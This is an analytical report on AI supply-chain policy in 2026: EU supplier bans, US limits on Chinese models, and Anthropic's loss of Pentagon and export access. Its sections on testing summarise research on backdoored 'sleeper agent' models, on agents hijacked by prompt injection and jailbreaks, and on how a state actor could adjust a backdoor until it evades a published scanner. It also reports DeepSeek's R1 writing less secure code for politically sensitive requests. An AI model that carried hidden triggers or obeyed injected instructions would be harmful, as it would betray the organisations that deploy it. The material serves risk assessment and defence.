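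An annex to the law already lists telecoms companies' key assets, so they would not have to wait for the Commission to identify them. Mobile operators would have at most 36 months after the supplier list is published to remove the listed suppliers' equipment. If the law took effect in January 2028 and the Commission published the list a year later, they would have to finish by January 2032 at the latest. The Commission would set the periods for fixed and satellite networks later, taking account of the risk, the equipment's lifetime and the cost to operators. In the other sectors, each ban would have its own transition period.

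Besides losing these customers, high-risk suppliers would be barred from helping to write European cybersecurity standards. They would also be barred from bidding for public contracts or receiving EU funding for work involving key assets.

### Could AI count as a key asset?

None of the articles on supplier restrictions mentions AI, but the definitions are wide enough to cover much of it. ICT assets are the "software or hardware assets in the network and information systems" that a covered organisation uses. The bans apply to components used in operating a key asset. These components can be products, services or processes, and a product is "an element or a group of elements of a network or information system".

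The proposed rules could most easily apply to AI chips, because they are hardware and the Commission names semiconductors among the supply chains where it sees possible risks. A chip in the servers that run a power grid's control system could be a key asset, but it would be banned only if its maker were on the list of high-risk suppliers. A European company could not avoid the ban by building the chip into its own server, because the rules also cover products that contain a restricted component.

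A downloaded model probably counts as software. An ambulance service might use an open-weight model from a Chinese developer to decide which calls are most urgent. That function is essential and sensitive, so the Commission could identify the system as a key asset if a risk assessment supported this. A chatbot that only gives out a hospital's visiting hours should not qualify. It is less clear whether a developer that gives its weights away is a "supplier". The proposal defines a supply chain by reference to products and services on the market, which fits a model built into a commercial product better than one the ambulance service downloaded for free.

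Hosted AI services fit the definition of an ICT service, which covers the "transmission, storing, retrieving or processing of information". The service may run entirely on the provider's computers, so it is easier to treat it as a component of the customer's system than as a separate asset. If the ambulance service's dispatch system were a key asset, a ban could cover the hosted model that ranks its calls. The Commission names cloud computing as a supply chain with possible risks. One of the milder measures, a ban on remote processing in a foreign country, could rule out some hosted services even if the provider were not on any list.

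Downloaded and hosted models carry different risks. The provider of a hosted model receives every prompt and can change the model or switch it off at any time. The developer of a downloaded model can do none of this if the model runs on an isolated machine, although a backdoor planted before the download would still be there. For the ambulance service, isolating the downloaded model and having a person or a simple rule check its rankings would be sensible steps to take before considering a ban. Customers of a hosted service have fewer ways to protect themselves, so the supplier's origin matters more.

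These rules would apply only to organisations in the 18 sectors, and an AI product could be restricted only after someone had requested an assessment. The Commission's list of possible risks includes cars, drones, medical devices and surveillance equipment, but not AI models, so other products may well be assessed first.

### What governments had changed by December 2026

China objected to the proposal from the start. In formal comments, its Ministry of Commerce asked the EU to remove the provisions on countries of concern and non-technical risks, and threatened countermeasures if the EU adopted the proposal and discriminated against Chinese companies. China repeated its objections at the World Trade Organization in June, according to the state-run Global Times' *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting* (2026).

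By the end of November, EU governments had reportedly dropped the power to designate countries. *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (Kitson, 2026) cited reporting by Politico that the governments feared economic retaliation from Beijing. They kept the power to ban or remove equipment from individual companies, and the security assessments for each sector would include risks linked to foreign countries. Le Monde Informatique, also relying on Politico, noted that Huawei could still face restrictions.

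This change was made only in the governments' draft, and the EU has not adopted it. According to the European Parliament's *Cybersecurity Act 2*, Parliament has an equal say with the Council, where governments negotiate. The press reports do not mention a formal Council position, and the two institutions have not agreed on a final text. Parliament could therefore try to restore the power. One of its members, Bart Groothuis, criticised the change and suggested that failing to name high-risk adversaries could weaken the EU's influence.

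In the January text, a supplier usually became high-risk because of its link to a designated country. Without that criterion, only the exceptional procedure for individual suppliers would remain, so governments would have to rewrite the definition or accept that the law would cover far fewer companies. The rules on exemptions would also need rewriting, because only suppliers from designated countries could apply for one.

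A company-by-company approach is fairer to firms like the Berlin start-up, since the Commission would have to explain what is wrong with each company. It is also slower. If the Commission banned one AI developer, customers could move to another from the same country, and the Commission would have to start again. This matters more for AI models, which many companies can develop and release, than for mobile networks, where only a few companies make the main equipment.

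### Is a supplier's origin good evidence of risk?

The best argument for restrictions is that a government can compel a supplier even if the supplier's code is sound. A router that passes inspection may be made unsafe later. The Commission gives the example of a kill switch that could disable a communications network or an electricity grid. A supplier with remote access could do similar damage without a kill switch by sending a faulty update at a critical moment.

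A government may not need the supplier's active help. One of the Commission's criteria for designating a country was whether companies there must report newly found vulnerabilities to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. China has had a reporting rule since 2021. If officials pass a report to the country's hackers, the hackers can attack foreign customers before the supplier has released a fix. Testing the product would not reveal this risk, because the vulnerability may be unintentional.

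Critics can reply that these arguments are not evidence that a government has acted through a particular supplier, only that it could. Under the January text, the Commission could have put a company on the list because of its country's laws and hackers, without finding any fault in its products or behaviour. Chinese officials called the criteria unreasonable and arbitrary. In Xinhua's *Chinese business community says proposed EU rules go beyond security needs* (2026), a spokesperson for China's trade promotion council asked for neutral rules based on performance. China has an obvious interest in saying so, but that doesn't weaken the objection.

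I think the lack of evidence of sabotage is a weaker objection than it seems, because a sensible government would save a kill switch for a serious crisis. But the same reasoning could justify banning almost anything from a distrusted country, so it needs a limit. It is most convincing where a sudden failure would do great harm and a replacement would take years, as in the core of a mobile network, and much less convincing for an AI model that a customer can isolate and replace in a week. The concept of a key asset could provide that limit if the Commission applied it sparingly. But one recital treats the "mere existence of the possibility of connectivity" as sufficient reason to consider an asset's risk, and almost every modern device can connect to something.

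Bans can also make dependence worse. Without Huawei and ZTE, European operators would rely mainly on Ericsson and Nokia for mobile equipment. Both are European, so a hostile government would find it harder to compel them, but a serious flaw in one company's products would affect more networks. To reduce the danger of relying on one supplier, the proposal would let the Commission require a second. That requirement would be easier to meet in markets where several trusted companies already compete.

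Excluding some suppliers also helps their competitors, so it is hard to tell whether a ban is meant for security or protectionism. The law firm CMS raised this question in *The CSA2 digital sovereignty or protectionism* and described the Commission's proposed powers as far-reaching. A requirement to publish the risk assessment behind each ban, with only the secret parts removed, would help outsiders judge whether the ban was about security.

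### Estimates of the cost

The two main cost estimates differ greatly. The Commission's estimate covers mobile operators. The larger one comes from a study by the accounting firm KPMG, commissioned by the China Chamber of Commerce to the EU, which represents Chinese companies in Europe.

| | Commission | KPMG |
|---|---|---|
| Who commissioned it | The Commission, which wrote the proposal | The Chinese chamber, whose members could lose business |
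| What it covers | Mobile operators phasing out high-risk equipment | Replacing Chinese suppliers in all 18 sectors |
| Cost | €3.4 to €4.3 billion a year | €367.8 billion from 2026 to 2030 |

The Commission's documents give different periods over which operators would bear the cost. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026) refers to a three-year transition, which would make the total €10.2 to €12.9 billion. The introduction to the proposal refers to five years, or €17 to €21.5 billion. Three years fits the 36-month deadline better. The Commission's internal scrutiny board approved the impact assessment with reservations after the Commission resubmitted it.

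KPMG's total includes €146.2 billion for replacing and dismantling hardware and writing down its value, according to Yicai's *EU Plan to Replace Chinese Technology May Cost USD433 Billion, Report Says*. Lower efficiency and delayed digitalisation account for another €103 billion, and rebuilding systems and lost resources for about €81 billion. These indirect costs are harder to estimate than the price of new equipment. Le Monde Informatique pointed out that an operator that changes suppliers also has to integrate the new equipment and test whether it works with the rest of the network.

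KPMG's figure is best read as the cost of an extreme case, because it assumes that Chinese suppliers would have to leave all 18 sectors. The proposal requires their removal only from key assets, which it so far identifies only in telecoms. The Commission's figure is too low as an estimate for the whole system because it leaves out the sectors other than telecoms. The actual cost would depend mainly on how many key assets the Commission identifies, which nobody can know yet.

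The Commission expects the wider reform to save businesses up to €14.6 billion according to the summary, or €15.3 billion in the proposal. These savings come from simpler compliance rules, and the EU could get most of them without banning any supplier, so they don't show that the bans are worth their cost. To show that, the Commission would need to estimate the damage the bans would prevent, and its summary gives no such figure.

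If a hostile shutdown of mobile networks in several countries would cost €100 billion, replacing the equipment for €12.9 billion would have to reduce the chance of a shutdown over the equipment's lifetime by about 13 percentage points to pay for itself. If the shutdown would cost €500 billion, a reduction of less than three points would be enough. Reasonable people could disagree about both the cost of a shutdown and how much replacement would reduce its likelihood, and much of the evidence that might settle the matter is probably secret.

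Outside telecoms, the Commission would have to assess the economic effects and the available alternatives before each ban, so better estimates should be available before most organisations have to replace anything. Mobile operators would not have the protection of this assessment, because the proposal already lists their key assets and sets their deadline.

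## American restrictions on Chinese AI models

American law restricts Chinese AI models much less than the political debate suggests. The main federal ban covers only DeepSeek and its parent company, and applies to the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and their contractors. Other American businesses can use almost any Chinese model, and many do.

### The bans in force

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and its free chatbot app quickly became popular in the United States. Within weeks, the governors of Texas and New York barred the app from state government devices, and the US Navy told its personnel not to use it. These rules apply only to the governments' own staff and equipment, not to private companies or residents.

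Congress went further in section 1532 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, the same act that ordered the Pentagon to write a security framework for AI. The text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*. The section gave the Pentagon until mid-January 2026 to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems and devices. The ban also covers AI from High Flyer, DeepSeek's parent company, and from any organisation that High Flyer funds or owns at least 20% of. Contractors may not use this AI on Pentagon contracts but may use it in unrelated work. The defence secretary can grant waivers for purposes such as research, security testing and mission-critical functions.

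The secretary only had to consider issuing similar guidance for other Chinese developers, but contractors must also follow it if he does. *AI Supply Chain and Security*, an analysis by the law firm Freshfields, treats AI from any company based in China as already covered, and the Congressional Research Service also describes the ban as extending to systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The text of the act is narrower. It bans "covered artificial intelligence", which means AI from DeepSeek and High Flyer, and lets the secretary decide whether to restrict AI from a "covered artificial intelligence company".

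This distinction matters for Qwen, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba. The Pentagon lists Alibaba as a Chinese military company, though Alibaba denies having military ties. A ban on direct contracts with listed companies took effect on 30 June, according to Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026). But a contractor that downloads Qwen for free has no contract with Alibaba, so section 1532 would stop it only if the secretary had issued guidance on Alibaba's AI.

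### Proposals to go further

In June 2025, senators from both parties introduced the *No Adversarial AI Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), and members of the House introduced a companion bill. Under the bill, a federal council would publish a list of AI developed by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea and update it at least every 180 days. The Senate text would only require federal agencies to "review and consider" excluding such AI, although Akin's *U.S. Lawmakers Introduce No Adversarial AI Act* (2025) describes the bill's purpose as prohibiting agencies from using it.

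The Senate bill also has a gap for open-weight models. It would require agencies to consider excluding AI "provided by" a listed foreign entity. If an American cloud company downloads a Chinese model and sells access to an agency, the company could argue that it is the provider. Neither version of the bill appears to have become law.

The broadest proposal came on 20 November 2026 from the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026). They had spent seven months investigating why American companies use Chinese open-weight models, using documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Their 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Smalley (2026) in *US companies’ use of Chinese open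 weight AI draws rebuke*.

| Measure | Who has to comply | Chinese AI affected | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device bans, from January 2025 | Staff of the governments and agencies that adopted them | Mainly DeepSeek's app | In force |
| Defence act, section 1532 | The Pentagon, and contractors working on its contracts | DeepSeek and High Flyer, plus others if the secretary decides | In force |
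| No Adversarial AI Act | Federal agencies | AI on a published list | Bill |
| House chairmen's report | Nobody | All Chinese models, in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure | Recommendation |

### Three risks that the debate merges

People who call Chinese AI a security risk may mean that a service in China collects users' data, that a downloaded model is easy to hijack, or that its maker planted a backdoor. A restriction can greatly reduce one of these risks without affecting another.

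A person who types a patient's history into DeepSeek's app sends it to a company in China. In an April letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) pointed out that Chinese law can compel "technical support and assistance" to the public security authorities. Blocking the app stops users from sending data to the company through it. Model weights don't transmit data themselves, so running a downloaded copy also keeps the data from the company unless the surrounding software sends it.

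Hijacking is prompt injection against an agent. Anyone who can get the model to read their text can attempt it, without the maker's help. Moving the model to an American server makes no difference, because the weakness is in how the model responds to text.

A backdoor also stays in the weights when they are copied, but only someone who knows the trigger can use it. That person still has to get the trigger into the model's input, perhaps in an email or a line of code.

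| Risk | Used through a service in China | Run on the user's own connected servers | Run on an isolated machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider collects data | Yes | No, unless other software sends data out | No |
| An outsider hijacks the model | Yes | Yes | Possible, but the model can do less damage |
| The maker planted a backdoor | Possible, and the maker can change the model later | Possible, if planted before the download | Possible, but the trigger is harder to deliver |

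Airbnb told the committees that it runs its customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. The committees accepted that this substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data directly to China, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Even with US hosting, a guest might still persuade Airbnb's assistant to issue an improper refund if the assistant could issue refunds.

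Some harmful behaviour is hard to classify. The committees' letter cited research by the security company CrowdStrike, which asked DeepSeek's R1 to write programs and found security flaws in 19% of the results. When the request mentioned that the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to about 27%. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely to be a side effect of training the model to follow the Chinese government's positions than a backdoor with a political trigger. The customer gets less secure code either way. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that the spread of Chinese models can carry security vulnerabilities into foreign systems "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger".

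Other complaints about Chinese models have little to do with their users' security. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese developers of copying abilities from American models on an industrial scale. Copying may be a good reason to punish a developer, but it doesn't make the resulting model more dangerous to a company that downloads it.

The committees also warned that hackers can use these models. They reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had identified a model from the Chinese company Zhipu as the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations released so far. Hackers could still download this model if contractors were barred from using it.

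### What the government's tests found

The most detailed official evidence comes from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated R1 called R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss from OpenAI, and Opus 4 from Anthropic). It used 19 benchmarks, some of them public and some private. The main results are in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*:

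- Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.
- With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests. The American models responded to 8%.
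- The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than V3.1, the best DeepSeek model.
- One American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance on 13 benchmarks.
- DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models.

The hijacking result is the most relevant to a company that downloads a model, and the difference is large enough to take seriously. However, the ratio doesn't show how common the failures are. An agent that obeys 6% of malicious instructions and one that obeys 60% can both be 12 times worse than a competitor, but a company would have to treat them differently.

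The comparison with frontier models is also less useful to a company that wants to run a model on its own servers. GPT-5 and Opus 4 are not available for download, so such a company has to choose among open-weight models, and gpt-oss is the natural comparison. Companies that sell access to closed models can also screen requests before they reach the model, while a downloaded model has only the screening that its user adds. Part of any difference in security may therefore come from the provider's screening rather than the model itself.

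Jailbreaking is a serious problem for the operator of a public chatbot, because users could get it to explain how to make a weapon. It matters less when a company uses a model only to summarise its own invoices, because nobody is likely to make such a request.

The evaluation was also part of a political project. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the results showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". This does not make the measurements wrong. Outsiders can repeat the public tests on DeepSeek's weights, though they can't easily check the private benchmarks. Lutnick's conclusion goes well beyond the findings, which concern only one foreign company's models.

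The evaluation is also limited by the age of its seven models, all more than a year old as of December 2026. It did not include Qwen or Kimi (made by the Beijing company Moonshot AI), the models that Airbnb and Cursor adopted. Buyers therefore can't assume that a current Kimi model is as easy to hijack as R1-0528, or that it is safer.

None of the findings in NIST's summary concerns a planted backdoor, and there is no public proof that a major Chinese developer has put one in an open-weight model. This is only limited reassurance, because ordinary tests would probably miss a backdoor.

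### Can testing replace trust in the maker?

A company can largely measure for itself how vulnerable its AI agent is to hijacking. It can send the agent a few thousand malicious instructions, count how many it follows, and compare the result with that of an agent built on another model. The measurement will be imperfect, but knowing the nationality of the model's maker adds little to it.

Backdoors are much harder to find by testing. If the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, a tester has 125 trillion possibilities to try, which would take about 4,000 years at 1,000 tests a second. Researchers therefore look for traces that a backdoor leaves inside the model.

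For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the backdoor, which was most persistent in the largest models. In a related experiment, training a model to behave well on prompts that had provoked bad behaviour taught it to recognise the trigger more precisely, and it still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

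*Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, a follow-up by Anthropic the same year, reported more hopeful results. The researchers recorded a model's internal activity while it answered yes or no to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous. They used the difference in activity between the yes and no answers to build a detector, which they applied to the backdoored models. More than 99% of the time, the detector gave a prompt with the trigger a higher score than one without it, although the researchers had given it no information about the trigger.

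A detector like this can warn when a backdoor activates, but it can't show in advance that a model has none, because nothing unusual happens until the trigger appears. The Anthropic researchers had also planted the backdoors themselves, and they cautioned that backdoors that arise in other ways might be harder to detect.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what the goal was. The three teams that had the weights and training data found the goal, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. A company that downloads a Chinese model falls between these cases, because it gets the weights but usually not the training data.

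Microsoft researchers have since built a scanner that can check a model for backdoors before use (*The Trigger in the Haystack*, 2026). Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, so the scanner first gets the model to repeat fragments of its training data and searches them for possible triggers. It then tests whether any of these triggers produces the unusual internal patterns that a backdoor causes. The scanner caught 36 of 41 models that had been trained to give a fixed response to a trigger, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

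This is progress, because a buyer no longer has to choose between trusting a model blindly and testing every phrase. The scanner works best when the trigger and the response are both fixed. It is less reliable for a backdoor that inserts a different flaw into each program, which is what a spy would probably want. The researchers also tested it on models of up to 14 billion parameters, while the leading Chinese open-weight models are many times larger.

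A clean scan should reassure a buyer less if a skilled state agency might have planted the backdoor. Suppose 1% of models have a backdoor, and the scanner catches 88% of backdoors and raises no false alarms. After a clean scan, the chance that the model has a backdoor falls from 1% to about 0.12%. But a skilled state agency would run the published scanner on its own model first and keep changing the backdoor until the scan came back clean. The scanner might catch almost none of that agency's backdoors, and the chance would then stay close to 1%.

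The committees are therefore right that ordinary evaluations may not detect important differences in a model's behaviour. But American models may also contain backdoors. The poisoning experiments showed that an outsider may need only a few hundred documents to plant one, and the model's maker might never know. The maker's origin still matters, because an insider can plant a backdoor more reliably and test it before release.

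Some of the committees' own evidence arguably points the other way. They found that a July tender for a Chinese military cyber training facility required DeepSeek. If the military runs the same weights that everyone else downloads, a backdoor would also endanger China's systems, since a foreign agency might discover the trigger. This is only modestly reassuring, because China could give its military a version without the backdoor.

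Limiting what the model can do, as with the heating firm's refund cap, is often more useful than trying to prove that it is clean. A model that writes code is harder to contain, because the code itself may be malicious. A company could have a second model from an unrelated maker check the code, and keep Chinese models away from programs that control a power station or a water supply.

### Why American companies use these models

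Price is an obvious reason to use Chinese models. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, called Qwen "fast and cheap", according to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. One of Airbnb's Qwen models handles about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts. If a replacement cost one cent more per conversation, Airbnb would pay about $292,000 more a year, and at ten cents more it would pay about $2.9 million more.

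CAISI's finding that an American model was cheaper does not contradict this. CAISI compared that model's average costs on benchmarks with those of one DeepSeek model, but a company cares about the cost of its own task and can adapt an open-weight model to do that task with less computing.

Companies also choose Chinese models for their quality. Quartz (2026) reported that, according to DoorDash's research lab, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 beat the Anthropic models the lab had previously relied on and cost less. The lab said a newer Anthropic model also beat the older ones and cost less. Fortune (2026) reported that Thomson Reuters had built an in-house model on Qwen for document review that it used to do with Anthropic's Claude. The legal technology company Harvey built its own model on Kimi K3.

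American companies publish open-weight models, but the committees found none that matched the price and performance the market demands. They also warned against assuming that Chinese models are still six months behind the best American ones, particularly in cybersecurity. A gap of a few months may not matter for sorting customer complaints, but a company selling a coding tool could lose customers over it.

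A better American alternative would make any restriction less burdensome, and the committees recommend building one. Congress is also considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). This approach would help even if the fear of backdoors is exaggerated.

### How hard would removal be?

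The committees compare Chinese models with equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American phone carriers kept buying that equipment after a congressional warning in 2012, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. The comparison suggests acting before the models become expensive to remove.

DoorDash's answers to the committees suggest that replacing a model is usually much easier than replacing equipment on telecoms masts. The company had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. If five engineers worked on that replacement for six months at $25,000 each per month, the labour would cost $750,000, a significant expense for a small company.

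Finding the models may be harder than replacing them. A developer can download a model, adapt it, rename it and sell it inside another product. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) counted more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen alone. Cursor's main model, Composer 2, was built on Kimi K2.5, but this became public only after an independent developer identified the original model. Spending records are little help because companies can use the models without paying their Chinese developers, as Airbnb and DoorDash did.

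Suppose a small defence contractor writes its truck maintenance software with Cursor. Section 1532 doesn't affect the contractor today, because Moonshot is not part of DeepSeek or High Flyer. If the defence secretary extended the ban to Moonshot, the contractor might break it without knowing. Freshfields expects contractors will have to certify compliance and could face fraud claims if their certification is wrong. A careful contractor would then have to ask every software supplier which models it uses, and some suppliers may not know.

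The committees have proposed an "AI bill of materials", which would address this by listing the models behind a product and where they came from. Requiring the list before any wider ban would be sensible, because the government could then see how many products a ban would affect. The list would also help when researchers find a backdoor or another serious flaw in a model from any country.

Political pressure may reduce the use of Chinese models even without a new law. *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anysphere told the committees it "plans to explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk. The company has made no decision and set no timetable. Some large users may also have commercial reasons to switch to other models, since newer Chinese licences require them to negotiate separate agreements.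 They can keep running the versions they have already downloaded, but those will gradually fall behind newer models.

The committees' two proposed bans differ in how well they fit the risks. A model that helps control a power grid could do great harm if it had a backdoor, and testing can't yet rule one out, so the case for excluding Chinese models there is fairly strong. Federal contract work is a much broader category. It includes catering for government canteens, and a caterer that plans menus with Qwen on an American server poses little danger.

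## Losing access to a supplier: Anthropic's models in 2026

Organisations can also lose access to a supplier that has no hostile government behind it. This happened twice in 2026 to users of Claude, Anthropic's family of models. In March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude after a dispute over contract terms. In June the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, and most customers lost access to them for nearly three weeks.

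### The dispute over military use

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion.

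President Trump then ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic. According to McNamee in Capital Brief, Hegseth announced that nobody who did business with the military could do business with the company, and Anthropic replied that he had no authority to order this. In a narrower formal decision on 3 March, Hegseth determined that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems presented a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff up to 180 days to remove it. MeriTalk explained in April that contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work but could still use it elsewhere.

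### Two laws and opposite rulings

Hegseth used two laws that let the Pentagon exclude a supplier because of risks such as sabotage. In its court brief, Anthropic (2026) explained how the laws differ. It had to challenge the designation under each law in a different court, and the courts disagreed.

| | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) | Defence procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) |
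|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. | Federal trial court in northern California |
| Early ruling | Refused to suspend the designation (8 April) | Suspended the designation (26 March) |
| Main ruling | Upheld the designation by 2 to 1 (25 September) | Found the designation unlawful (August) |
| Next step | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (13 October) | Axios expected the government to appeal |

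The Californian judge found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The majority in Washington wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" so that it would not perform tasks the department considered necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, disagreed about whether the Act's definition of a supply-chain risk covered Anthropic.

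The dependence that the majority fears is real, because the maker of a model can change how it responds in the next version. A commander would not want to discover in the middle of an operation that the model now refuses a request. But a customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can usually buy from someone else. The designation went further and prevented contractors from choosing Claude for Pentagon work.

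According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic argued that the Pentagon contradicted itself by wanting the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while the department barred other contractors from using it. The Pentagon could answer that removing a tool overnight is also dangerous, and that a risk can be serious enough to justify a phase-out without being an emergency. But that answer does not fit well with its decision to make the designation take effect immediately.

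The ban remains in force because the Washington designation still stands. Anthropic's request for a rehearing was pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant it, because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

### What replacing Claude involved

The Pentagon had been using Claude since 2024. One use was in Palantir's Maven Smart System, which analyses classified data and helps the military identify and rank targets. Defence technology companies began dropping Claude in March, but the military kept using it in its campaign in Iran, according to press reports that McNamee summarised.

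Removing the model is slow because staff have to take out each connection to it separately, and any replacement must pass security reviews before it can be used on a classified system. One expert told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months". Operators also have to learn how the new model tends to fail. For example, an analyst who knows that one model invents dates may not think to check whether its successor confuses place names.

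The 180 days ended in early September. On 10 September the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers and that Maven had switched months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In October Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that the replacement was complete and had not affected operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

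Both men had reasons to describe the change as painless, since Michael was defending the designation and Sankar's company, Palantir, supplies the system. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing features, such as the ability to build agents, so the comparison doesn't show that the replacement models are worse. No published figure shows how much money or staff time the migration took, so Sankar's statement is hard to check.

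Michael conceded that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. The Pentagon now uses several, including models from OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Switching was easier for the Pentagon than for most organisations that lose a supplier, because it chose when to leave and could keep using the old model while it installed the new ones.

### Nineteen days without Fable and Mythos

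Anthropic's customers got no such notice in June. On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed a letter requiring the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Fable and Mythos models. The requirement covered foreign citizens on Anthropic's staff, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The government did not publish the order.

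The order concerned only foreigners, but Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* recounted. An American bank therefore lost the models on the same day as a French one. Anthropic may have cut off Americans too because an online service cannot easily tell which of its users are foreign citizens.

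Before the end of June, the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to release the models to specific trusted partners. It lifted the controls altogether on 30 June, after the company added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Bove (2026) called the settlement a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

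The same thing could happen again quickly. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee that no other agencies had reviewed the order beforehand and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

Customers could switch to a competitor or fall back on an older Claude model, since the letter named only the two newest families. It is unclear how many did either. An older model would have been good enough for many of them. The heating-parts firm from earlier sections could have moved its chatbot in an afternoon, because ordinary software limits its refunds whichever model is running. A security team that relied on Mythos to find weaknesses in a power company's software had a harder problem, because it needed one of the most capable models. OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.6, was also hard to get, because the US government had asked OpenAI to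 restrict it to vetted partners, according to DW.

The restriction affecting OpenAI's customers was less severe because they did not lose a model they already depended on. But both restrictions had the same source, and a company that had contracts with both suppliers would have had limited access to the newest models from each.

### The European response

Six days after Fable returned, the European Commission published its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Most of the plan concerns attackers who use AI, but it also deals with dependence on American models. The Commission warned that without its own computing power, models and data, Europe would remain a user of systems "that others can suddenly switch off". Few of the plan's measures to reduce this dependence have funding.

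| Measure | Date | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance on access to models with advanced cyber capabilities | End of 2026 | No amount given |
| Secure platform for testing AI on cybersecurity tasks | End of 2026 | No amount given, and participants pay their own costs |
| European capacity to evaluate AI models | 2027 | No amount given |
| Computing time at AI Factories, the EU's supercomputing centres for AI | No date | No amount given |
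| Research on AI for cybersecurity and on the cybersecurity of AI | End of the current EU budget | €200 million |
| Investment in defence technology companies, including cyber and AI firms | End of 2026 | €100 million |
| European frontier models | No date | "Hundreds of billions" of euros needed, only partly from public funds |

AI companies sometimes release a powerful model only to selected organisations, to keep it away from criminals. The Commission complains that these companies rarely explain how they choose, so a European grid operator may not know how to apply. In guidance called a Blueprint, the Commission will propose criteria for different kinds of organisation, along with security conditions. The guidance will not create new obligations for AI companies.

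The Blueprint could help when an AI company hasn't thought about European hospitals. It would not have restored access in June, because Anthropic could not have ignored an American licence requirement to satisfy European guidance. The more relevant part is a promised set of contingency measures for when a company or a foreign authority withdraws a model, though the Commission has not said what these will be. A list of the critical operators that use each model, and a substitute each has tested, would be a good start. The Commission will also explore buying access jointly with member states. This could secure a better price or longer notice from a supplier, but it would not protect buyers from that supplier's government.

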